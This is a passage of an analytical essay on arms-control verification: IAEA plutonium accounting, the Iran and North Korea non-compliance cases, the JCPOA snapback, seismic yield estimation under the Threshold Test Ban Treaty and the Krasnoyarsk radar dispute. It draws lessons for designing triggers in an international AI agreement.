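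A patient thief would take a little each month, so inspectors also have to add the months together. How much monthly balances help then depends on the kind of error. Random errors partly cancel out because they are high in some months and low in others. But if a badly calibrated tank reads 1% high every month, that systematic error stays in the total, which is no more accurate than a single annual balance. Real plants have both kinds of error, so they fall somewhere between the last two rows.

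Checking an instrument against a known standard can reduce a systematic error, which repeated measurements cannot remove. The agency also relies on seals and cameras, which INFCIRC/153 calls "important complementary measures". They can show that nobody opened a door, even when weighing the material cannot rule out a loss.

### Missing plutonium in Japan and Britain

Large discrepancies have taken years to resolve. Lyman describes a fuel plant at Tokai in Japan where the unexplained amount had reached about 69 kg of plutonium by 1994. Much of it was probably dust inside the sealed boxes where staff handled the material. The instrument that measured the dust had an error of about 15%, or 10 kg, so the agency could not rule out the loss of a significant quantity. It asked the operator to cut the boxes open, and the operator objected. The operator agreed to clean the plant, at a cost of about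 $100 million, only after a campaign group made the dispute public. By November 1996 it had brought the unexplained amount below 10 kg.

In January 2003 Japan admitted a larger gap at its Tokai reprocessing plant, which since 1977 had measured 206 kg less plutonium than estimates of the incoming fuel implied. The government soon reduced the gap to 59 kg and blamed a calculation error, according to The Japan Times' *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (2003). The government attributed most of the rest to liquid waste and radioactive decay, but Lyman doubts that anyone could know those amounts so precisely.

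The agency's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, acknowledged that the plant had measured its waste poorly but said the agency "remains confident" that nobody had diverted any material (UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms* (2003)). He may well have been right, since nothing in the public accounts suggests theft at either plant. But his confidence must have depended on evidence beyond the plutonium balance, such as surveillance and the agency's wider knowledge of Japan.

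The Thorp plant in Britain shows that accounting can detect a real leak, but slowly. In 2005 a broken pipe there leaked liquid containing about 190 kg of plutonium. The accounting staff noticed an anomaly eight months after the leak began, before any safety alarm went off. Four years earlier, the operator and European inspectors had described the plant's "near real time" accounting as fully operational.

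### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Even a perfect balance covers only the material that a government has declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had built several secret nuclear facilities while the agency was inspecting its declared ones.

The agency's 35-country Board of Governors responded in 1992 by reaffirming the agency's right to carry out "special inspections", including at places a country had not declared. A year later the agency began a reform programme that led to the Model Additional Protocol of 1997. Besides their stocks of uranium and plutonium, countries that accept the protocol report on a much wider range of activities, such as nuclear research and the manufacture of enrichment equipment. Inspectors can visit more places, usually at a day's notice, and wipe surfaces to check for microscopic traces of uranium or plutonium.

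The protocol is meant to check whether a country's declaration is complete as well as correct. If the agency finds no sign of diversion or of undeclared activity anywhere in the country, it can conclude that all nuclear material there remains in peaceful use. It may then inspect less often and allow itself more time to detect a loss at declared plants. Lyman objects to relaxing these checks because the agency's own head of safeguards has conceded that the protocol cannot guarantee the discovery of every secret site. The protocol is also voluntary, so a country that plans to cheat can decline to sign it.

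### From the inspectors to the Security Council

Article XII.C of the agency's founding statute sets out what happens when inspectors find a violation:

1. The inspectors report "any non-compliance" to the Director General.
2. The Director General passes the report to the Board.
3. If the Board finds non-compliance, it reports the case to all member countries, the UN Security Council and the UN General Assembly.

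The statute uses the word "shall" for each report, which in theory makes the process "clear, straightforward, and automatic", according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case*. The third step, however, depends on a vote by governments, and that vote has no deadline. The agency's staff supply a technical assessment, but *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA* argues that the rules give the staff and the Board too little detail about what counts as non-compliance.

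Paragraph 19 of INFCIRC/153 offers a second route. The Board can act if it concludes that the agency is "not able to verify" that all the material under inspection has stayed out of weapons, even without proof that anyone took any. Before acting, the Board must consider how much assurance the inspections have provided and give the country every reasonable opportunity to reassure the Board. The country cannot take the finding to arbitration, although it can take most other disputes under the agreement there.

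The clause that lets the Board report an inability to verify is the most useful one in the system for an AI agreement, because a government gains less from locking out inspectors if the lockout is itself a ground for action. Its weakness is that the Board "may" report but does not have to, so a majority can choose to wait.

### North Korea once, Iran twice

The Board has been quick on one occasion and slow on two others.

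| Case | Early evidence | Finding of non-compliance | Board sends the case to the Security Council |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea | 1992 | April 1993 | April 1993 |
| Iran, first case | June 2003 | September 2005 | February 2006 |
| Iran, second case | 2019 | June 2025 | September 2026 |

North Korea had declared that it extracted a small amount of plutonium once, but the IAEA's samples suggested that it had done so several times. In February 1993 the agency asked for a special inspection of two undeclared waste sites. North Korea refused and then announced that it was leaving the NPT. On 1 April the agency's Board found that North Korea was not complying with its safeguards agreement and that the agency could not verify that no nuclear material had been diverted. It reported both findings to the Security Council, which urged North Korea to comply but imposed no sanctions. North Korea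 tested its first nuclear bomb in 2006.

The first Iranian case moved much more slowly. In 2003 the agency reported that Iran had hidden enrichment work for many years. The Director General wrote of "failures" and then of "breaches", and the Board deplored them but avoided the term "non-compliance", which would have obliged it to report the case to the Security Council. Britain, France and Germany were negotiating with Iran at the time, and persuaded it to suspend enrichment temporarily. The Board made its finding only in September 2005, after Iran had resumed some of the suspended work, and based it on the Director General's report of November 2003. The finding therefore followed a change in the talks rather than new evidence of a violation. Even then, the Board waited until February 2006 to report the case to the Security Council. It could wait because, as *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance*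 explains, the finding and the reports that follow can come at different times.

The second case began with traces of uranium at places Iran had never declared. By June 2025 the Director General had concluded that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and activities at three sites, all part of a secret programme that ended in the early 2000s. The Board had already passed five resolutions calling for cooperation. On 12 June it found, in the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), that Iran's failures to cooperate since 2019 amounted to non-compliance. It found separately that the agency could not verify that no nuclear material had been diverted. It put off deciding when to report to the Security Council. Nineteen countries voted in favour, three against and 11 abstained, according to AFP's *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'* (2025).

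Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States later joined in. Inspectors have not returned to the key sites since. In November 2025 the Board passed another resolution, and Iran responded by cancelling an arrangement for resuming inspections there (Davenport, 2025, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*). By June 2026, in the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026), the Board was complaining that the agency had been unable to check a large stock of declared HEU for a year, although the agency aims to detect a loss of such material within one month.

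On 9 September 2026, 15 months after the finding, the Board voted by 23 to three, with eight abstentions, to send the case to the Security Council (AFP, 2026). Russia and China voted against, and either can veto new measures in the Council. UN sanctions on Iran had already returned in autumn 2025 under a separate procedure.

### How political is the finding?

Iran called the June 2025 finding political and said that no agency report had mentioned non-compliance or diversion, according to Iran International. The second point is a weak defence, because the Director General had reported undeclared nuclear material, and the Board decides whether that amounts to non-compliance. The Board found only that the agency could not rule out diversion.

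The accusation that these decisions are political is more convincing when it is about timing. In both Iranian cases, governments knew the main facts long before they voted, and they chose when to make a formal finding of non-compliance. There is a reasonable argument for letting them choose. The delay in 2003 helped European negotiators obtain a suspension of enrichment, and an early referral might have ended the talks. A finding can also make inspection harder, as Iran's reaction in November 2025 showed.

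But the same freedom makes the trigger unpredictable. A government considering a violation cannot tell from the statute whether the Board will act in two months or three years. Because the finding sends the case to the Security Council, governments that do not want that consequence may delay making it. Members of an AI oversight board would be tempted to do the same if their finding would halt training in their own country or an ally's. A deadline for the vote, with a default outcome if the board missed it, would at least prevent indefinite delay.

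## The Iran nuclear deal: sanctions that return unless a vote stops them

In the IAEA cases, nothing happened to a suspected violator until a majority of governments voted to act. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran reversed this for its main penalty, UN sanctions, which would return automatically unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted.

Iran negotiated the deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), with Britain, China, France, Germany, Russia, the United States and the European Union. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, most of them for 10 or 15 years, in exchange for relief from sanctions.

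### Limits worked out backwards from a year

The negotiators built the limits on uranium around "breakout time", the time Iran would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb if it stopped complying and used everything it had. One bomb takes about 25 kg, close to the IAEA's significant quantity. Breakout time covers only producing the material, and turning it into a weapon would take longer, according to the Arms Control Association's *Understanding the JCPOA*. When the talks began, Iran's breakout time was a matter of weeks. US negotiators had instructions to extend it to one year and keep it there for at least a decade, according to Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020).

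Breakout time depends mainly on how many centrifuges (machines that enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas) a country has and how much partly enriched uranium it can feed into them. The deal limited both. The durations below come from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Longevity of Major Iran Nuclear Agreement Provisions* (2015).

| | Before the deal | Limit | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
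| Installed centrifuges | More than 19,000 | 6,104, all of the oldest model, the IR-1 | 10 years |
| Centrifuges enriching uranium | About 10,200 | 5,060 | 10 years |
| Stock of low-enriched uranium | About 10,000 kg | 300 kg | 15 years |
| Enrichment level | Up to 5% | 3.67% | 15 years |

A simplified calculation shows how a target of one year becomes a number of centrifuges. Suppose that enriching natural uranium for one bomb takes 5,000 units of work and that an IR-1 does one unit a year. Both are round numbers close to the usual estimates. Then

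breakout time = work needed ÷ (number of centrifuges × work each does in a year)

With 5,060 centrifuges, the answer is just under 12 months. With 19,000, it is about three.

The stockpile matters because enriching uranium to 3.5% takes roughly two-thirds of the work needed to reach weapons grade. If Iran kept enough of this uranium for one bomb, the same 5,060 centrifuges could enrich it to weapons grade in about four months. An agreement can therefore allow a larger stockpile in return for fewer centrifuges.

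The result is sensitive to the assumptions. If an IR-1 does 0.9 units a year instead of one, 5,060 of them take 13 months. Before the deal, an analysis from the Washington Institute, a think tank, estimated that 6,500 centrifuges would give a breakout time of about nine months, or seven to eight if Iran also kept 500 kg of low-enriched uranium. The analysis also raised the question of which assumptions the US government had used to reach a year.

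The one-year breakout time was also temporary. After seeing Iran's confidential plans for newer centrifuges, the Institute for Science and International Security (2016) estimated that it would fall to four months by the deal's thirteenth year.

Even so, this is a good way to choose a threshold. The parties first decide how much time they would need to notice a breach and respond, then work out which limits would give them that time. They can argue about the inputs separately, and they have a reason to revise the limits when the technology improves.

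### How the snapback works

On 20 July 2015 the Security Council unanimously endorsed the deal in Resolution 2231. The resolution also set out the procedure for restoring sanctions, which diplomats call the "snapback". The full text appears in the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015). The steps are:

1. A state that participates in the deal notifies the Council of an issue that it "believes constitutes significant non-performance".
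2. Any Council member may propose a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If nobody does so within 10 days, the Council's president must.
3. The Council votes within 30 days of the notification.
4. If it adopts no such resolution, the provisions of six earlier resolutions apply again from midnight GMT after the thirtieth day.

The state that complained can stop the process during the 30 days by telling the Council that the issue has been resolved.

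A Security Council resolution needs nine votes out of 15, and any of the five permanent members (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) can veto it. This normally helps the accused country, because one friendly permanent member can block sanctions. Under the snapback, members instead vote on whether to continue the sanctions relief, so a veto brings the sanctions back. Britain, France or the United States could each guarantee their return, even if Russia and China both objected.

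The Montreal Protocol's 50% cut in CFCs also applied by default, but a large enough majority could have cancelled it. Under the snapback, one permanent member can restore the sanctions even if all the others object.

### "Significant" in whose opinion?

The deal's limits are precise, but the trigger does not mention them. The complaining state only has to believe that there has been "significant" non-performance, and Resolution 2231 doesn't define "significant". Nobody has to find that Iran has exceeded a limit. The Council stated only an "intention to take into account" the views of the states involved and any opinion from an advisory board.

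In principle, a participant could invoke the snapback because Iran held 301 kg of low-enriched uranium, or ignore a stock many times larger. Vague wording had let a majority at the IAEA delay a finding, but it could not do so here because the snapback requires no finding. The procedure protects well against a violation going unanswered, but it does little to stop a participant from restoring sanctions without good reason.

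The main restraint on a false alarm was that using the snapback would probably destroy the deal. The resolution records Iran's warning that it would treat any return of the sanctions as grounds to stop honouring the deal. This made the snapback a poor response to a small breach, and may help to explain why the European participants waited so long. By June 2025, Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60%, far beyond the limit of 3.67%, and they still hadn't used it.

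A clause for AI could avoid this problem with graduated consequences, such as a short halt to one company's training run before a general pause.

### The United States tries first, in 2020

The United States left the deal in 2018 and restored its own sanctions. In August 2020 it notified the Security Council of significant non-performance by Iran. Most Council members denied that a country outside the deal could use the snapback, and the Council did not act on the notification. A month later the US government declared that the UN sanctions had returned, but almost every other government acted as if they had not.

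In an argument that the United Nations (2020) circulated as an official document, the United States claimed that Resolution 2231 gave it a "fixed right" to start the process. The resolution names the "JCPOA participants", including the United States. The government argued that leaving had changed only its position in a "non-binding political arrangement", and that this could not alter a Council resolution.

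The resolution has no provision for a participant that leaves, so the wording supported this argument more than the argument's reception suggests. But on the American reading, a government could abandon its own commitments and still punish Iran for breaking Iran's. A sentence stating whether a party keeps the right to complain after it leaves or stops complying would have settled this. Without one, somebody had to judge whether the notification was valid, and the resolution didn't assign anyone to do it.

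The same gap would be dangerous in an AI agreement, because a country that had resumed training could try to invoke a trigger against a rival that was still following the limits.

### Britain, France and Germany succeed in 2025

The snapback was due to expire on 18 October 2025, ten years after the deal formally took effect. On that date, Resolution 2231 would end and the Council would drop the Iranian nuclear issue from its agenda, unless the sanctions had already returned. Britain, France and Germany sent their notification on 28 August. If they had sent it three weeks later, the 30-day period would not have finished in time.

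No Council member proposed a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted, so South Korea, which held the presidency, introduced one on 8 September, according to Security Council Report (2025), a research group that follows the Council. The resolution failed on 19 September, with four votes in favour, nine against and two abstentions, according to the United Nations. Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted for it, and South Korea abstained on its own draft. The draft needed nine votes in favour to pass, so it would have failed even if no member had a veto.

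A week later the Council rejected, by the same margin, a proposal to extend the deal's term by six months, to 18 April 2026. According to the United Nations, Denmark, France, Greece, Panama, Sierra Leone, Slovenia, Somalia, Britain and the United States voted against it. The sanctions returned at the end of 27 September, GMT.

The sanctions freeze Iranian assets abroad and ban arms deals and ballistic missile tests. They also prohibit Iran from enriching uranium or extracting plutonium, and block nuclear trade with it, according to FDD (2025), a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on Iran.

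Russia and China denied that the three governments had the right to start the process. One objection, in a paper circulated by the United Nations (2025), was that a complaint must first go through the deal's own dispute procedure. Resolution 2231 is unclear on this point. It "encourages" participants to use that procedure, but its paragraph on notification does not require them to. The deal itself, however, describes notification as an option for a participant whose complaint remains unresolved.

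The three European governments still had a much stronger case than the United States had in 2020, because they had never left the deal. Most Council members accepted the European case.

### Sanctions that Russia and China do not recognise

Russia and China maintain that all the sanctions ended for good on 18 October 2025. Britain, France, Germany and like-minded Council members consider the earlier sanctions restored, along with the committee that oversees them and its panel of experts (Security Council Report, *Iran*, 2026).

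The disagreement has crippled enforcement. The committee agrees its reports by consensus, and the appointment of the experts also requires consensus, so two members can block both. Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) describes how they did so:

- In March 2026 Russia and China held up the Council's entire programme of work to keep a briefing on the committee off it. They also rejected the committee's draft report.
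- In April they apparently opposed an American request to update the sanctions list and turned down the candidates for the expert panel.

The United States held the March briefing anyway, after winning a procedural vote by 11 to two. The dispute also held up unrelated business. By July the Council had gone longer without agreeing on its committee chairs than in any year since 1979, when it began recording the decision, according to Security Council Report's *July 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026).

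On 17 September 2026 Russia and China vetoed a one-year extension of the mandate for the expert panel monitoring UN sanctions on Iran. Eleven Security Council members voted for the extension. The panel had never started work because the Council could not agree on whom to appoint (Nichols, 2026, *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*). An American diplomat said the experts would have exposed prohibited cooperation between Iran and its partners, while Russia's ambassador said the proposal had no legal basis, according to the Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026). France raised the possibility of enforcing the sanctions by other means. Western governments could copy the monitoring team that replaced a similar UN panel on North Korea after Russia ended that panel with a veto in 2024.

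The sanctions returned by default, but appointing the people who monitored them and renewing their appointments still required agreement. An AI pause that began automatically could fail in the same way if a party could then block the inspectors or their budget. The inspectors' mandate should therefore continue by default for as long as the pause does.

### Inspectors stay shut out

The return of sanctions did not cause the lockout of inspectors and has not ended it. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA after the strikes of June 2025, two months before the European notification. It later allowed some inspections at undamaged sites, but all except those at the Bushehr power station stopped when a second round of strikes began in February 2026.

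Iran's ambassador to the IAEA said in September 2026 that the damage made safe access "materially impossible". Iran's president said the country would accept verification, but only as part of a wider diplomatic agreement (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). In November the United States, Britain, France and Germany replied that the IAEA's head saw no technical obstacle, and accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed*, 2026).

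The missing stock of 60% uranium would contain up to 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten times the IAEA's significant quantity. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating, but the agency cannot verify how many centrifuges Iran still has or where the uranium is. Without that information, nobody outside Iran can reliably estimate its breakout time.

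## The Threshold Test Ban Treaty: a limit that could only be estimated from afar

Inspectors in Iran could count centrifuges and weigh uranium as long as Iran gave them access. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a limit that neither could check so directly. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty prohibits underground nuclear weapon tests with a yield (explosive energy) above 150 kilotons, about ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. One kiloton (kt) is roughly the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT. Neither side had inspectors at the other's test sites, so each had to estimate the yield of the other's tests from the tremors they sent through the Earth.

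The threshold was probably set at 150 kt because that limit disturbed the American weapons programme least. *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974* (2007), a memoir from the Soviet side, recounts that the negotiators drafted the text in about three weeks and printed it with a blank for the threshold. According to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993), the head of the US arms control agency had recommended 75 kt, and President Nixon proposed 100 kt in Moscow. The US side then raised its offer to 150 kt because the defence secretary would accept nothing lower. Seismic stations abroad could have monitored any of the three limits, so what seismologists could measure had little to do with the choice.

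### From a tremor to a yield

American analysts relied mainly on P waves, which are pressure waves that travel through the body of the Earth and usually reach a distant station first. They averaged readings from many stations into a magnitude, on a logarithmic scale like the one used for earthquakes. They then converted the magnitude into kilotons with a formula based on past explosions of known yield:

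magnitude = a + b × log₁₀(yield)

Here *b* determines how quickly the magnitude rises with the yield, and *a* is the magnitude of a 1-kt explosion. The value of *a* depends on the local geology. The rock deep beneath the American test site in Nevada is unusually hot and absorbs much of a P wave's energy. The rock beneath the main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, is old, cold and solid, so an explosion of the same yield there produces a larger signal abroad.

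The US government kept its own coefficients secret, but Khalturin, Rautian and Richards (1998), in *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions*, quote published values for both sites:

- Semipalatinsk: magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀(yield)
- Nevada: magnitude = 3.92 + 0.81 × log₁₀(yield)

The logarithm of 150 is 2.18, so a test at the 150-kt limit at Semipalatinsk has a magnitude of 4.45 + 0.75 × 2.18 = 6.08. An analyst who put that magnitude into the Nevada formula would get a logarithm of (6.08 − 3.92) ÷ 0.81 = 2.67 and estimate the yield at about 467 kt, roughly three times the limit.

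To avoid this, analysts subtract a correction for the "bias" between the two sites before using the Nevada formula. The yield estimate depends heavily on the size of that correction.

| Correction subtracted from the magnitude | Estimated yield of a true 150-kt Soviet test |
|---|---|
| None | 467 kt |
| 0.2 | 264 kt |
| 0.35 | 173 kt |
| 0.4 | 150 kt |

American officials had good reason to expect this problem. In 1965 the United States set off an 80-kt explosion called Longshot on an Alaskan island, and the Nevada formula gave an estimate of 300 kt.

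### A correction half the right size

When the two countries began observing the limit in 1976, the US Air Force's monitoring centre reported Soviet tests well above 150 kt. The Carter administration protested privately, and the Soviet government rejected the charge. In 1977 the centre's scientific panel agreed unanimously that the estimates needed a correction, but recommended only about half of what the seismic data suggested. *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests* (Evernden and Marsh, 1987) gives the official correction as 0.2, when the evidence already pointed to at least 0.4 for Semipalatinsk.

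Evernden and Marsh complain that the government never explained its choice. Van der Vink and Paine say the panel was being cautious and wanted to be fairly sure it didn't underestimate a Soviet test. The risk was real, because if the correction had been 0.1 too large, a Soviet test of about 200 kt would have appeared to be 150 kt. But the panel built its safety margin into the estimate, so officials who saw only the yields could mistake the margin for Soviet cheating. It would have been better to report the most likely yield and require a larger excess before making an accusation.

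People who believed the Soviet Union was cheating claimed yields of 260 to 800 kt, according to the Geophysical Institute's *nuclear test detection*. With a correction of 0.2, a legal 150-kt test would seem to have a yield close to the bottom of that range. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, treated Soviet violations as fact in *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984). The Reagan administration repeatedly told Congress that violations were "likely".

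Besides the large magnitudes, its case rested on the marked growth of the biggest Soviet tests in Kazakhstan in the late 1970s, which looked as if the Soviet Union had started at the limit and then gone past it. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for Congress, mentions a simpler explanation, that the Soviet Union had moved its larger tests there from an Arctic site. It also notes that Soviet officials had offered to let Americans calibrate the Kazakh site. Calibration would improve the estimates for old tests as well as new ones, so a government that had been cheating would have had good reason to refuse.

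Seismologists could also check the P-wave results against surface waves, which largely bypass the hot rock deep under Nevada. Sykes and Cifuentes (1984), in *Yields of Soviet underground nuclear explosions from seismic surface waves*, used surface waves to calibrate the P-wave formula for Kazakhstan. They found that the seven largest Soviet explosions from 1976 to 1982 were nearly identical in size and close to 150 kt.

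Even with a correction of 0.45, Evernden and Marsh calculated an average of about 175 kt for five of the largest tests, slightly above the 150 kt limit. They expected further seismological work to explain the excess and saw no technical advantage in testing at 175 kt instead of 150. The seismic evidence was therefore strong against violations of 300 kt or more, but it could not rule out small ones.

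The US government increased the correction several times over the following decade, but it maintained the charge even after changing the method that had produced it. In June 1988 the head of the US arms control agency told Congress that the evidence of a "likely violation" had grown stronger. Asked to explain, he said that the United States could not verify compliance beyond reasonable doubt. The IAEA's Board can also act on an inability to verify, but it reports that separately from a finding of non-compliance. The US government did not soften its wording until 1990, when it said that "past evidence suggested" that some tests had exceeded the limit.

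### What a "factor of two" means

Officials described the uncertainty in their yield estimates as a factor of two. For a true yield of 150 kt, this means that 95% of estimates should fall between 75 and 300 kt, and half should fall between 118 and 190 kt.

The Defense Department told Congress that a Soviet test measured at 150 kt might, "with 95 percent probability", be as large as 300 kt. That wording made an unlikely error sound almost certain. The chance that a 300-kt test would be measured at 150 kt or less is about 1 in 40. The Office of Technology Assessment calculated that the chance falls to about 1 in 1,600 for two such errors in a row and about 1 in 64,000 for three. It concluded that a country trying to cheat could not rely on random error, which might just as easily make a 300-kt test look like 450 kt.

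The longer odds are too reassuring, however, because they hold only if the errors are independent from test to test. The same study attributes most of the uncertainty near 150 kt to the uncalibrated Soviet site. An error in the site correction would bias every yield estimate in the same direction, as a badly calibrated tank in a plutonium plant biases every measurement made with it. If the Americans had been underestimating Soviet yields and the Soviets had known, they could have exploited the error repeatedly. A few explosions of known yield would have removed most of that error.

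### An allowance for small excesses

Even the country carrying out a test could not predict its yield exactly. The Soviet Union raised this problem in the spring of 1974, and by 1976 the two sides had agreed on what officials nicknamed the "whoops" clause. FAS's *Threshold Test Ban Treaty* reproduces the understanding, under which "one or two slight, unintended breaches per year" would not count as a violation, though either side could ask for consultations about them. The United States added that it would check that each breach was not part of a wider attempt to exceed the limit.

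The clause sensibly excused a device that turned out more powerful than its designers had intended. But it did not specify how far above 150 kt a foreign estimate had to be before anyone could call the test a breach, and it gave no number for "slight".

Foreign estimates would often have been too high even without bias. The Office of Technology Assessment calculated that if the Soviet Union exploded 20 devices of exactly 150 kt and the United States measured them to within a factor of two, there was a 92% chance that at least one estimate would be 225 kt or more. When analysts applied the same methods to both countries, about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 could appear to exceed the limit, as could about the same number of American tests.

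The study compares the treaty's limit to a 55 mph speed limit. Police ignore a radar reading of 58.7 mph but stop a driver at 65, and by that standard a violation would become likely only at an estimated yield of about 180 to 190 kt.

How well such a margin works depends on the accuracy of the measurement. With a factor-of-two uncertainty, about a quarter of tests with a true yield of 150 kt would be estimated at above 190 kt. If the uncertainty fell to a factor of 1.3, only about 4% would. A margin also cannot make up for a wrong correction. With the official correction of 0.2, a typical 150-kt test would be estimated at about 264 kt, well outside any reasonable allowance, so the parties needed to agree on both the correction and the margin.

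### Calibration had to wait for ratification

The original treaty contained most of the remedy. Under its protocol, the two countries would test only at designated sites and exchange information about the rock there. They would also exchange the yields of two explosions for each geologically distinct area, so that each side could match its seismic readings to known yields.

Neither country had to provide this information until both ratified the treaty, which they did only in 1990, 16 years after signing it. President Carter set the treaty aside to pursue a complete test ban. Later, senators hesitated to ratify it partly because they doubted that the United States could measure Soviet tests well enough, although ratification would have brought data that would improve those measurements. The two countries exchanged the information in June 1988, before ratification. By 1990 they had carried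 out roughly 500 underground explosions while the treaty's limit remained unratified.

Neither side could have fully relied on the data, because the protocol gave it no way to check the yields the other announced. A government planning to cheat could have described a 200-kt calibration shot as 150 kt, and its later 200-kt tests would then have looked legal. It was also unclear how accurate the measurements had to be. In 1974 American officials considered a factor of two good enough, but the Reagan administration wanted a factor of 1.3, the accuracy it claimed for CORRTEX, an American on-site method.

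Van der Vink and Paine argue that the administration used the dispute over accuracy to delay a complete test ban. Neither was neutral. Van der Vink had directed the Office of Technology Assessment study, and Paine worked for an environmental group that had set up seismic stations near the Soviet site. But they quote a former Pentagon official who wrote that opponents of a ban regarded CORRTEX's limitations as "virtues", because arguing about CORRTEX used up time. A government that dislikes a limit can always ask for better measurements, unless the parties have agreed in advance how accurate the measurements must be.

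### Measuring each other's explosions in 1988

CORRTEX uses an electrical cable in a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and instruments at the surface record how quickly it shortens. Analysts calculate the yield from the speed of the shock wave and the properties of the rock. The method needs the host country's cooperation, so it cannot detect a secret test. For a yield near 150 kt, misjudging the distance between the bomb and the cable by just one metre changes the estimate by about 50 kt.

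In August and September 1988, each country let the other's scientists measure a nuclear explosion at its own test site, in the Joint Verification Experiment. CORRTEX readings of the American explosion ranged from 155 to 163 kt, above the legal limit of 150 kt. The State Department insisted that the test had complied, and the Soviet news agency TASS reported that distant Soviet seismic stations had measured 140 kt. The CORRTEX readings were well within the method's stated error, but a rule that counted every reading above the limit as a breach would have put the United States in violation.

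*Regional seismic recordings of the Soviet nuclear explosion of the Joint Verification Experiment* (Priestley, Walter and colleagues, 1990) estimated the explosion's yield at 118 kt, using recordings from four seismic stations within 750 km. The estimate relied on a type of wave that is much less sensitive than P waves to the hot rock under Nevada. The joint experiments also confirmed the bias between the sites.

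The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits the experiments with making ratification possible. In June 1990 the two governments agreed on a new protocol, which provided for on-site inspection of tests planned to exceed 35 kt and measurement by methods such as CORRTEX above 50 kt, alongside seismic monitoring. The US Senate approved the treaty unanimously that September, and it entered into force on 11 December 1990, seven weeks after the last Soviet nuclear test.

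### Calibrating an AI trigger first

Governments negotiating an AI trigger could hold their joint experiment before the limit takes effect. If the trigger were a test score, evaluators from both sides could run the test on the same few models to see whether one side's methods consistently gave higher scores. The agreement could then state the correction for any consistent difference, how far above the threshold a score must be to count as a breach, and how a joint technical panel would revise either number. Governments should begin exchanging data when they sign, so that they are not arguing over uncalibrated results if ratification is slow.

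AI tests also have measurement errors, and they would be harder to calibrate than seismometers. A nuclear explosion has a true yield, which the country that sets it off can measure to within about 10% from the radioactive products. There is no such independent measure of the danger from an AI model, so two governments could use joint experiments to bring their scores into agreement and still not know whether the threshold was in the right place.

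## The ABM and INF treaties: disputes over what counts as a forbidden system

When American analysts overestimated the size of a Soviet test, both governments still agreed that a nuclear bomb had gone off. Under two other treaties, they disagreed about what kind of system one side had built. The biggest dispute under the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 was over whether a radar in Siberia was meant to warn of an attack or to track satellites. The biggest dispute under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 was over whether a Russian cruise missile could fly 500 km or more.

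### Where a radar may stand

The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), or ABM Treaty, prohibited the United States and the Soviet Union from defending their whole territory against long-range nuclear missiles. The two countries hoped this would slow the race to build more of those missiles. With a 1974 protocol, the treaty allowed each country one defended area with up to 100 interceptor missiles.

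Each side could count the other's interceptor launchers by satellite. Radars were a harder problem, because one that warns of incoming missiles can look much like one that guides interceptors towards them. A government could have spent years building large radars across the country, described them as early warning, and then added the interceptors at short notice.

The negotiators dealt with this by requiring each country to place new early-warning radars "along the periphery of its national territory and oriented outward". A radar there can detect approaching missiles but is badly placed to direct a defence of the interior. Satellite photographs show where a radar stands and which way it faces, so the other side could check compliance without relying on the owner's account of the radar's purpose.

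The two sides also limited the strength of phased-array radars, which steer their beams electronically. FAS's *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972) defines strength as average power in watts multiplied by antenna area in square metres, and sets the limit at three million. A radar averaging 10,000 watts with a 300-square-metre antenna would be exactly at the limit. But the negotiators exempted radars "for the purposes of tracking objects in outer space" without specifying how to recognise one. Whether a radar above the limit was allowed could therefore depend on its purpose, a question the location rule had mostly avoided.

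### The Krasnoyarsk radar

In July 1983 an American satellite detected a ten-storey radar that had been under construction for several years near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*. *The ABM Treaty and National Security* (Bunn, 1990) puts the radar about 740 km from the nearest Soviet border, facing north-east, away from that border.

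The Soviet Union replied that the radar was for tracking objects in space, which would have made it legal. American officials pointed out that it resembled eight other Soviet early-warning radars and filled a major gap in their coverage. They saw no convincing reason to build a space-tracking radar of that design, facing that way, at that site.

At least one Soviet official agreed with them. In an internal note of December 1986, Vitaly Katayev (1986) wrote that the radar "indeed contradicts" the location rule because its antenna faced inwards. He also recorded that the Americans were disputing the "numerous explanations" they had received about space tracking.

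For four years Soviet leaders tried to get something in return for giving up the radar. In 1985 they offered to stop building it if the United States gave up early-warning radars at Thule in Greenland and Fylingdales in Britain. In November 1987 six senior officials signed a memo, *Considerations on issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty*, which suggested that, as a last resort, the Soviet Union dismantle the equipment if both countries agreed not to withdraw from the treaty for ten years. In 1988 Mikhail Gorbachev proposed turning the site into an international space research centre.

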